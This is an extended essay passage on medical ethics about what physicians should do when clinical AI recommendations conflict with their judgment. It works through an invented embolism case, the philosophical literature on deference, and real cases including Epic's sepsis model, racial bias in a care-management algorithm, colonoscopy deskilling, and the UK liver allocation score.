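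Binding recommendations are most practical for insulin dosing, but even there, evidence on whether overrides help patients is missing. Clinicians at LDS Hospital declined about 6 per cent of the program's doses, but that figure does not show how many of their refusals were right. Comparing the patients whose doses were declined with other patients would not settle the question, because clinicians probably decline doses for the more complicated patients. A hospital could run a fairer test with its ethics committee's approval. Whenever a physician wanted to change a dose by a small and safe amount, the hospital would randomly give the patient either her dose or the program's, then use the next blood test to measure how close the result came to the target. After several hundred such disagreements, the hospital would know whether its physicians' overrides were helping, and the reasons physicians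 had typed in might show which overrides to keep allowing.

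## What a physician should do when the algorithm disagrees

Even if a hospital knew how often its physicians' overrides helped patients, a physician who disagreed with the program would still have to decide what to believe about her patient before deciding what to do. If the program is usually right, the disagreement gives her some reason to suspect that she has made a mistake. Philosophers and bioethicists dispute how strong that reason is, and whether the program's answer should ever simply replace her own.

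### A small clot in a patient who bleeds easily

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) works through the problem with an invented patient. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), but the clot is small and in a small branch.

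Doctors usually treat an embolism with anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. As many as 30 per cent of people with an untreated acute embolism die, though that figure is for acute embolisms in general, not ones this small. Some studies suggest that such small clots may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

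Pozzi and colleagues imagine a hospital with a program called PE-TER, which recommends treatments for embolism. They know of no real program that does this. They suppose that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and that hospitals have used it routinely for more than five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant for a patient, but Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient looks stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

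How much this disagreement should trouble Dr Parker depends partly on how often she and the program are right. Suppose a program answers a simpler yes/no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, a physician does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Only the program is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases, and only the physician is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. So when they disagree, the program is right 18 times out of 26, or 69 per cent of the time. If they were equally accurate, each would be right in half of the disagreements, and their records would give the physician no reason to prefer either answer. PE-TER and Dr Parker are about equally accurate, so she needs some other reason to choose.

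### The case for following the program

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, look ahead to programs that are better than physicians. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physician should base her medical verdicts on the most reliable source available.
2. AI systems will eventually surpass physicians in accuracy, reliability and knowledge.
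3. Physicians will then have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with those of the AI.
4. Many of these systems will be black boxes, whose workings nobody can meaningfully follow.
5. Patient-centred medicine requires physician and patient to share information, deliberate together and reach a common understanding.
6. A physician who follows a black box cannot offer this, because she cannot tell the patient why its recommendation is right.

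So a physician who fulfils her duty about what to believe will violate the ideals of patient-centred medicine. Bjerring and Busch mean this as a warning about black boxes. Because of step 3, Pozzi and colleagues nevertheless treat Bjerring and Busch as leading representatives of what they call the deference approach.

The embolism case cannot refute step 3, because PE-TER is only as good as a clinician and the duty arises only when the program is better. To test the argument, suppose instead that a trial had shown that elderly patients with small clots and a history of bleeding did better on PE-TER's recommendations than on their physicians' choices. Dr Parker could then justify monitoring only with a reason the trial had not already taken into account.

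Bjerring and Busch accept that a physician's tacit knowledge, the trained eye that comes from years of treating patients, might give her a reason to depart from the algorithm. But they put the burden of proof on her and discuss how she might be "excused" from following the superior system. Pozzi and colleagues object that this ranks clinical experience below the program from the start. The objection is fair where the two perform equally well. It has less force against a program that has beaten physicians at the bedside, because those physicians could use their trained eye and still did worse. A program that has beaten physicians only on written cases hasn't been tested against that trained eye.

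Step 6 is also too strong. Even if Dr Parker cannot say how the program reached its recommendation, she can tell the patient what it recommends, how well it has done for similar patients and why she would choose differently. That gives the patient much, though not all, of what patient-centred medicine requires.

Grote and Berens (2020) defend deferring to an algorithm without assuming that it is better than the physician. In their example, as Pozzi and colleagues describe it, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a possible skin cancer differently, with about equal confidence. They call this "peer-disagreement" (quoted in Funer's 2022 paper *The Deception of Certainty*), meaning a disagreement between two parties who are equally competent at the task. Grote and Berens admit that the dermatologist will struggle to decide how much weight to give the algorithm when she cannot see how it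 works. They still think that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts.

Counting the experts' votes makes sense only if they answered the same question as the physician, with at least as much information. Specialists who labelled photographs of skin, for example, never touched the patient. For small clots there may be no reliable labels, because experts disagree about treatment, and a program trained on what physicians usually did would only reproduce their habits. It is also hard to establish that a program's stated confidence equals a physician's, because their estimates of "80 per cent" are comparable only if both are right about 80 per cent of the time when they give that figure.

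The physician could also average the two estimates. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model", in which one adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales them so that they sum to one. To use invented figures, Dr Parker might put the chance that a full dose causes a serious bleed at 12 per cent, and PE-TER might put it at 4 per cent, giving a combined estimate of 8 per cent. If monitoring alone carries a 6 per cent chance of equally serious harm, the combined estimate favours monitoring, although PE-TER's estimate favours the drug.

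However, the combined figure is useful only if both estimates deserve equal weight. If nobody entered the patient's history of bleeding, 4 per cent is an estimate for a different sort of patient, and averaging wrongly moves Dr Parker's estimate towards it. If the program did have the history, and she is reacting to a terrible bleed she saw last month, averaging keeps half of her mistake. So before combining the two figures, she has to find out why they differ.

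### When an authority's word replaces the evidence

Pozzi and colleagues trace the appeal of deference to the idea of epistemic authority. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* (2025) cites a common definition of epistemic authorities as people we conscientiously judge to be better than we are at finding the truth in some field. Pozzi and colleagues use a more demanding account by the philosopher Keren (2007). On his account, an authority who states a belief gives her listeners a pre-emptive reason to share it, which means a reason to disregard their other evidence on the question.

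People weigh ordinary evidence together, as when Dr Parker considers a nurse's report that the patient has turned pale along with the blood pressure and the scan. An authority's word can instead replace other evidence. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together drops a neighbour's opinion on the question, because the pharmacist knows far better what that opinion is worth. But he would be foolish to disregard his own kidney disease if the pharmacist doesn't know he has it. An authority's word can reasonably replace only the evidence that the authority has taken into account or would know how to discount.

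Dr Parker also differs from the pharmacist's customer because she has plenty of evidence and skill. The usual argument for deferring to experts concerns novices, who don't have enough of either to answer a question reliably on their own.

Whether PE-TER could have pre-emptive authority over her therefore depends on what information it uses, and Pozzi and colleagues describe this in ways that lead to different answers. They first say that the program can adjust its advice for patients with a high risk of bleeding, but later suggest that it may rely mainly on the CT scan. They also say that it compares the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy", although this patient has kidney disease and has bled before.

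If PE-TER used only the scan, or compared the patient with healthier people, its recommendation applies to a different kind of patient. Dr Parker's knowledge of the earlier bleeding is then like Meehl's broken leg, and she should rely on it. But if the program used the full record, it has already accounted for the kidney disease and the bleeding, and she should not lower the dose again for the same reasons. She can still use what she has seen and heard at the bedside. The patient's bad experience with anticoagulants might be medical evidence if it was a serious bleed missing from the record. If it was a frightening month of nosebleeds and blood tests, it may hardly change the risk, but it does affect what the patient is willing to accept.

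An algorithm can have pre-emptive authority over a limited question even when the physician has information it lacks. Dr Parker could accept PE-TER's estimate of how often people with this medical record bleed in place of her own, and still decide against the full dose because of something outside the record. Pozzi and colleagues would abandon the idea of authority here altogether, because a program's output usually has to be weighed with other evidence. But they allow exceptions where the output can stand alone, such as detecting diabetic eye disease from images. These exceptions suggest that a program's authority varies with the task, which is a reason to define its limits carefully rather than give up the idea.

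Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, question medical AI's authority on other grounds. They adopt the view that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method underlying their practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. This difference helps explain why doctors find AI's results hard to assess. But a program may still have authority on a question where careful trials have found it more reliable than doctors, because patients have reason to care about the results as well as the method.

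Clinicians often stress that the software lacks information about the patient. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Twenty-five had used AI imaging tools in research or practice. Several respected the tools' accuracy but said that their own judgment draws on the patient, not just an image. A melanographer, a technician who photographs skin for signs of cancer, listed details missing from the image, such as how long the mark has been there, whether it itches and how it feels to the touch.

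A patient could type most of that list into a form, so this advantage may shrink as programs receive more kinds of information. According to the same interviews, inexperienced clinicians had the most to gain from an expert guide but were the least able to notice its errors. Experienced clinicians, who could notice them, tended to consult the AI only after making up their minds.

### Opacity and the need for reasons

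Dr Parker has to know which facts PE-TER used so that she doesn't count the same fact twice, but she may be unable to find out if the system is opaque. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence the program can process, the harder it is for her to see which of them shaped its recommendation.

Holm (2023) distinguishes two views about when clinicians may use the output of an opaque system. On the Explanation View, they need access to an explanation of why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. Holm defends the Explanation View. London (2019) argues that accuracy matters more than explanation, partly because doctors prescribed drugs such as aspirin for decades before anyone knew how they worked. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that evidence from outside the algorithm that it is reliable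 can justify a user in believing its output, even if the user doesn't understand how it works.

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found the same split. Some articles held that physicians need not understand every part of a black box as long as somebody can validate its results. Others warned that physicians could become technicians who blindly follow its recommendations.

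Validation shows how often a program is right about a group of patients, but not whether a particular patient is an exception, which is what the physician wants to know in a disagreement. The comparison with aspirin is helpful here, because a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works still has a list of the patients who should not take it. Dr Parker similarly needs to know what data PE-TER received about this patient and whether anyone has tested it on elderly people with a history of bleeding. She can learn both without knowing how the program works internally. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can meet the need for explainability if it comes with further safeguards.

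If the software allows it, Dr Parker could also delete the bleeding history from the form and run PE-TER again. If the recommendation stays the same, the history made no difference to it. The recommendation could still be right, because the danger from the clot might outweigh the risk of bleeding, but she would know to check how PE-TER handles bleeding history.

Explanations that separate software generates after the algorithm has made a recommendation are less dependable. Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that such explanations may not improve users' understanding and may give them a false sense that the recommendation is justified. This fits the earlier finding that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

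The patient may want reasons too. *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* argues that an explanation should be available to anyone who asks, but that physicians have no general duty to give one unasked. A patient who is afraid of bleeding will probably ask. Dr Parker can explain why she prefers to monitor. She can also give the reasons a physician would have for choosing the full dose, but she should admit that she doesn't know whether those reasons played any part in PE-TER's recommendation.

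### The power to overrule

Several laws and professional guidelines require that a human be able to overrule the program. Pozzi and colleagues connect this requirement with meaningful human control, a principle from debates about autonomous weapons. Under this principle, people rather than computers should stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. People may also catch mistakes that the software cannot detect.

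This requirement lets Dr Parker overrule the program but doesn't specify when she should. Pozzi and colleagues criticise a guideline that lets humans overrule AI predictions "when necessary", because it leaves each user to decide what is necessary. A physician who dislikes algorithms could reject good advice and still comply. Their criticism also shows that a physician can have the power to overrule a program and still have a duty to defer to it. Even if a hospital gives Dr Parker the final say, she could be wrong to overrule a program that is more reliable than she is on the question at hand.

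Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, to show that overruling an algorithm can be dangerous. Staff overrode the ride's computerized safety system, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that there are few documented accidents of this kind with medical AI. The comparison is also loose, because keeping a rollercoaster stopped does little harm, while following PE-TER's advice could cause a fatal bleed.

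Overruling an algorithm can also burden the physician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she rejects it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Some physicians in her position will order the biopsy because that is easier to defend, even though they have learned nothing that makes cancer more likely.

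### Asking a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2022) proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician in charge must ask another physician for an opinion when an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her initial diagnosis. They argue that two physicians can explain their reasons, learn from each other and share responsibility, and that neither can do this on equal terms with a machine. The physician in charge still makes the final decision, so the rule limits her less than requiring a colleague's agreement would, but more than requiring her to record a reason for overriding the system.

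In commentaries on the proposal in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Luxton (2022), in *AI decision-support*, observes that the colleague supplies a third opinion, since the AI has already given the second, and that the rule keeps a person in charge of the decision. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, challenge the idea that a physician must justify her diagnosis only when another opinion differs from it. Pozzi and colleagues develop this point in their later article, noting that a physician and a program can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), who call this "false confirmation" and warn that it makes a mistaken clinician more certain.

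In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the program was right about 900 and the physician about 800. They disagreed about 220 patients and were both wrong about 40. Kempt and Nagel's rule would send the 220 to a second physician and miss the 40. But those 40 were only about 5 per cent of the 780 patients on whom the two agreed, while the physician was wrong about 160 of the 220 on whom they disagreed. A hospital that can get second opinions for only some of its patients would therefore benefit far more from getting them when the physician and the program disagree. The rule is a sensible way to use colleagues' scarce time, as long as nobody takes agreement as proof that both are right.

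Agreement means even less when the two opinions are not independent. Everett and colleagues found that a language model was much more likely to list a physician's diagnoses after it had received them. Many of the experienced clinicians whom Partridge and colleagues interviewed used AI mainly to check decisions they had already made. That check is worth little if they also tell the software what they decided.

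Pozzi and colleagues have two objections to using the rule in the embolism case. They say treatment works only if it starts promptly, so waiting for a colleague could harm the patient, and that a colleague might recommend a third treatment and leave Dr Parker more confused. Neither objection is very strong here. Dr Parker plans to withhold the drug and watch, so if the patient is stable enough for that, there is time for a telephone call. The delay would matter much more if the patient were collapsing. If the colleague suggests a third treatment, Dr Parker has learned that the choice is less clear than she thought.

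### Letting a disagreement stand

Pozzi and colleagues think that all these positions share a mistake. Each treats disagreement as a contest that one side must win, when it may show that the evidence is uncertain or that the two sides have different information. They distinguish several possible causes of disagreement. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or make recommendations that reflect different values. A full dose guards against the clot, while monitoring guards against a bleed, and no test of accuracy can settle which risk the patient should prefer to take.

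A physician who learns the source of a disagreement can repeat a test, gather more evidence, change a dose or refer the patient to another specialist, rather than just accept or reject the recommendation. In the embolism case, Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every kind of disagreement.

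The short course deserves more suspicion than Pozzi and colleagues give it. A compromise between two recommendations can be worse than either. Even a short course may cause a bleed if the patient's gut is prone to bleeding, and it may not be enough if the clot is dangerous. Dr Parker needs evidence that it suits this patient, and being halfway between two other plans isn't evidence. She would also be acting against PE-TER's recommendation, which was a full dose. Pozzi and colleagues say she would not be overruling the program, because she would have taken its advice into account. But if the hospital had made the recommendation binding, she could not give the short course even after considering that advice respectfully.

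An editorial in the same journal supports their general approach. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue that physicians should treat a disagreement with AI as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. Jongsma is an author of both pieces, so the editorial is not independent support, but its practical suggestions are useful. It recommends that programs show how uncertain their predictions are and warn users when important information about a patient is missing. It also cautions that expressing too much uncertainty when the evidence is strong can mislead users as badly as overconfidence.

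### Deciding within the hour

Dr Parker can't leave a disagreement open for years, as scientists can. If she has an hour to decide, she may still doubt who is right when it ends, but the patient will either have received the drug or not. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, written after a 2025 discussion in Oxford, leaves open which disagreements need to be resolved, the question she most needs answered.

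The example in that statement is easier to decide than the embolism case, where either mistake could kill. A 68-year-old has symptoms that could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and would send the patient home, while the program flags a high probability of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. An unnecessary night in hospital is unpleasant and costs money, but a heart attack at home may be fatal. Unless the physician is very sure, she should admit the patient, and she can do so without deciding which diagnosis is more likely.

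Dr Parker can still use the distinctions that Pozzi and colleagues draw if she takes them in a sensible order. She should first check what information PE-TER received, which takes a few minutes. If the history of bleeding was missing, she can enter it and run the program again, and the disagreement may disappear. If the history was included, she should consider what other information she has that PE-TER didn't receive. The patient's stable appearance might count, but only if such an appearance predicts who can safely go without treatment. Meanwhile, she can ask the patient about the bad experience with anticoagulants and whether the clot or another bleed worries them more. If the patient clearly prefers the risk of the clot, Dr Parker has a good reason to monitor, even if PE-TER estimated both risks perfectly.

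*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes a four-step procedure for medical trainees called SEED, which stands for surface, explore, evaluate and decide. SEED is compatible with the warning against a standard protocol because it sets the order of the steps but leaves the answer open. It would also help a tired physician remember the first step.

These steps will not always settle the matter. The program may have had every fact Dr Parker has, and the patient may have no preference or be too ill to express one. If PE-TER had the better record with patients like this, Bjerring and Busch's argument would apply, and she should follow the program's recommendation. If their records were equal, the best remaining step is to telephone a colleague, as Kempt and Nagel recommend. If the colleague is also unsure, either choice is defensible. With monitoring, Dr Parker can still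 start the drug if the patient gets worse, whereas she cannot undo a bleed. That advantage depends on the staff noticing a growing clot in time to treat it, so she would have less reason to prefer her plan to monitor on a ward too busy to watch the patient closely.

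## Non-maleficence and the harms of binding recommendations

If Dr Parker's hospital had made PE-TER's recommendation binding, she would have had to give the full dose, and any bleed that followed would have been partly the hospital's doing. The duty of non-maleficence therefore seems to count against binding recommendations:

1. Binding recommendations cause some patients harms that a physician free to refuse would have prevented.
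2. Causing a harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size.
3. So physicians should keep their discretion even if patients would do somewhat better on average without it.

Premise 1 is probably true of any program that makes mistakes, since physicians would catch at least a few of them. But without premise 2, a larger benefit to other patients could outweigh the harm from those mistakes.

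### When both policies injure patients

Premise 2 explains why a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five with his organs, and it resembles Beauchamp and Childress's view that non-maleficence is stricter than beneficence. But a physician who sets an insulin drip too high also injures her patient. If binding dose recommendations prevent some of these overdoses, the hospital is weighing one set of injuries against another, not an injury against a benefit.

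Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians who choose doses freely seriously injure 30 of every 1,000 patients. A binding rule spares 15 of those 30 but injures 5 others, because nobody may correct the program's dose. The total falls to

30 − 15 + 5 = 20.

The rule causes 5 injuries and prevents 15, so it does more harm than good only if each injury it causes counts more than three times as much as each one it prevents. A defender of discretion has to explain why injuries the rule causes should count that much more, when physicians themselves caused the other 15.

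A hospital that knows of a safer method and keeps the more dangerous one shares responsibility for the results, because it employs the physicians, supplies the insulin and decides who may set the dose. This counts against the argument that the hospital would cause the 5 injuries if it imposed the rule but merely fail to prevent the 15 if it did not.

A better answer is that a binding rule could make a physician knowingly injure her patient, whereas most medical injuries are accidents. This supports exceptions for facts that someone else can check, such as the planned stop in feeding, more than it supports a general right to reject doses.

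Premise 2 also applies more strongly when the physician would otherwise do nothing. If a program recommends risky surgery and the surgeon would leave the patient alone, wrongly operating would injure him, while wrongly refusing would fail to help him. A hospital could therefore give surgeons more freedom to refuse a recommended operation than to perform one the program did not recommend. It could not apply this rule to every treatment, because withholding antibiotics from a patient with sepsis can kill him.

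### One mistake repeated across many patients

A flaw in a program can affect more patients than one physician's dosing error because it can affect everyone whose care depends on the program. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a model from a few decades ago that predicted fewer complications from pneumonia in patients with asthma. These patients did have fewer complications in the data, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care. A hospital that treated them as low risk would have removed the care that kept them safe. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

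A faulty update can also make software fail. The UK's national program for offering donated livers received one on 11 September 2019, when the transplant service introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* describes how an "unexpected and untested change" altered the number of patients on the liver program's lists of candidates. The service removed the change eight days later. The review doesn't report whether anyone missed a transplant because of it.

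### A program in an unfamiliar hospital

A program may work where its developers tested it and fail elsewhere, because other hospitals have different patients and record their care differently. The best-known example is an early version of a sepsis warning from Epic, an American company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged only a third of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

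The model only issued warnings, so physicians could treat patients it had missed. If the hospital had required them to treat every flagged patient and nobody else, about 1,700 patients with sepsis would have gone untreated and about 6,100 without sepsis would have been treated. But the model also flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom physicians had not given antibiotics promptly.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own records before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also found that the original model did little or no better than guessing when they counted only predictions made before physicians had started to investigate or treat a possible infection. It had been relying partly on signs that physicians already suspected one.

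These results concern old software and don't show how well Epic's current model works. But they show that a hospital should test a program on its own patients before making the recommendations binding, and count only predictions that come early enough to help. It would also have to repeat the test as its patients and practices change.

### Bias that physicians did not correct

A program can also be accurate on average and still treat one group unfairly. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it ranked Black patients too low. At the score that qualified patients automatically,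 Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the bias would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Physicians could recommend patients whose scores fell below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers worked with the developer to make the program predict patients' health as well as their costs, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

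This is evidence against relying on the physician to prevent such harms. She sees her patients one at a time, and she cannot tell from a single score that Black patients across the country have to be sicker to get it. Physicians' own decisions may also have contributed to the lower spending that the program learned from. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the choice of what to predict often matters more than a program's inputs, such as race or age, where developers often look for bias.

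### Losing the skill to disagree

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the task. Omeljančiuk and colleagues warn that relying too much on AI may erode clinical judgement. If it does, a binding recommendation could harm patients later, when the program fails and the physician can no longer do the work herself.

The most discussed evidence comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres where doctors had begun to use software that marks possible growths in the bowel during an examination. They compared examinations done without the software, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the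 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 734 of them with the software, up from 795 in the earlier period, and critics suggested that the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Deskilling alone would not easily explain this if the software works. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

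If the deskilling effect is real, it can occur even when recommendations aren't binding, since the Polish doctors were free to ignore every mark on the screen. A binding rule might make it worse by removing any reason to form an independent opinion.

The same finding can support opposite policies. One is to keep physicians in practice, for example by having them do some examinations without the software. The other is to rely on the software more, because a physician who has lost the skill is less useful as a check on it. The better policy depends partly on how often patients need the unaided physician. Suppose that the software is available for 95 of every 100 colonoscopies, and that detection in the other 5 falls by 6 percentage points. Patients still gain overall if the software raises detection in the 95 by more than

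(5 × 6) / 95 ≈ 0.3 points.

If the software is available for only half of the examinations, it has to raise detection by more than 6 points. This calculation assumes that the failures are scattered. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital's software for a month would leave it relying entirely on physicians who were out of practice, so even a hospital with reliable software has reason to have its physicians sometimes practice without it.

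### How the United Kingdom ranks patients for livers

Britain has used a largely binding algorithm to allocate scarce donated livers since 2018. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that about 700 people were on the waiting list and that 69 had died in the previous year before they could get a liver.

Under the earlier system, the most urgent patients came first. Otherwise, a liver usually went to the transplant centre assigned to the donor's hospital, and doctors there chose who received it. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant replaced that choice with a national ranking for livers from brain-dead donors. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, these make up about half of all donated livers. The rest come from donors whose hearts have stopped, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre still decide who gets them.

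For most adults, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a program combines 21 facts about each patient with seven about the donor. It then works out the score in three steps:

1. It predicts how long the patient would survive over the next five years with this liver.
2. It predicts how long the patient would survive over the same five years without a transplant.
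3. It subtracts the second figure from the first.

The service offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's doctors can refuse it if it doesn't suit their patient, and the offer then passes to the next patient. But the doctors can't give the liver to another patient they think needs it more.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had been waiting for two years when the BBC interviewed her. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation, report that she discovered the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and she learned that no physician could override it and she could not appeal.

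### Why younger patients scored low

The five-year limit is the main reason younger patients fare badly. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 14. But if nothing after the fifth year counts, the younger patient's gain is 5 − 3 = 2 years and the older patient's is 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

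Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh shows the same pattern. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures. The score's formulas predicted that the older group would typically survive 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one, compared with 861 and 1,573 for the younger group. The older patients' median score was 1,317, nearly twice the younger patients' 706. Because almost everyone's predicted survival with a transplant is close to the five-year limit, the score mainly measures how soon patients are likely to die without one.

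Whether this is a mistake depends on what the score is for. The British Liver Trust describes three possible goals: helping the patients in greatest need, getting the most years from each liver, or giving the liver to whoever would gain most from it. The service chose the third, and by that standard the five-year limit leads to the wrong ranking for many young patients. By the first standard, it may be right to put the older patient ahead. Olive McGowan, the service's chief nurse, defended the score to the BBC on this ground, arguing that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list. The surgeon Nigel Heaton replied that young patients who wait for years also deteriorate, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

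The developers set the limit at five years because they had data for that long. A patient group warned them in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate how much younger patients would benefit.

The score also leaves out suffering. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, describes a patient whose itching was so severe that they could hardly sleep. Doctors had listed the patient in a separate category for unusual conditions, which meant a longer wait. The organisations want quality of life to count, though they admit it is hard to measure across different diseases.

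### Why patients with cancer were passed over

The service used separate formulas for patients with and without liver cancer, based on different sets of patients. As a result, changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" could lengthen predicted survival without a transplant, and so lower the score. Narayanan and colleagues report that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to the problem. Researchers could find the fault only by running simulated patients through the formulas, which looked reasonable when read.

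A reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues offers a partial counterargument. It cites a reply in *The Lancet* arguing that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that an early transplant may fail them because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but not using a formula that treats cancer itself as a reason to expect a longer life.

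### Were the doctors' choices fairer?

The earlier system was also unfair. Two equally ill patients could have different chances of a transplant because they were waiting at different centres, and a doctor choosing among her own centre's patients could not compare them with sicker people elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues add that individual physicians traditionally made transplant decisions with little formal reasoning or accountability.

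Younger patients also waited longer under that system. According to BBC News, people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days, and the headline's "four times longer" refers to this growth. The disadvantage therefore predated the algorithm but became much larger after its introduction.

The scheme seems to have reduced deaths at first. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking patients by benefit led to fewer deaths on the waiting list than letting each centre choose. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen.

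The scheme's longer-term results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 11 per cent of adults who joined the list in the year to March 2017 died or left it because their condition had worsened within a year of joining. That figure was 6 per cent in the scheme's first year, 12 per cent in the year from March 2020 and 8 per cent in the year from March 2023. The share who received a transplant within a year rose from 71 to 74 per cent at first, then fell to 61 per cent by 2023. The pandemic and shifts in the supply of livers make it impossible to attribute these changes to the score alone. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the early improvement came from sharing livers nationally, which the service could have done with a different formula.

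An override by Meredith's doctor would have helped Meredith by taking the liver from another patient. Insulin dosing is different, because correcting one patient's dose takes nothing from the others. If every doctor could move her own patient up the liver list, patients with the most insistent doctors would gain. Non-maleficence can't settle the matter, because some patient goes without a liver under any rule. An appeal to a panel that can see the whole list would be fairer than a veto by an individual doctor.

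Even so, the discretion that remains has helped some patients. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. In *NLOS*, its response to a draft official review in September 2025, the charity describes the livers that centres still allocate themselves as a lifeline for some of these patients, because doctors can use them to make up for the national score. It wants centres to keep this discretion until a new system has proved fair.

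### What has changed

The service updated the score's formulas in October 2022, partly to correct the treatment of cancer patients. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being in hospital from the formulas for patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

The official review went further. According to PSC Support, its draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, consider more than the risk of death, and introduce an appeals process immediately. It also proposed a calculator that would show how the scheme sets a patient's priority. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written a 2023 criticism of the score's implausible results.

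Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. He is right as long as livers are scarce, but this is no reason to keep a formula that fails to achieve its purpose.

### Are a program's mistakes easier to correct?

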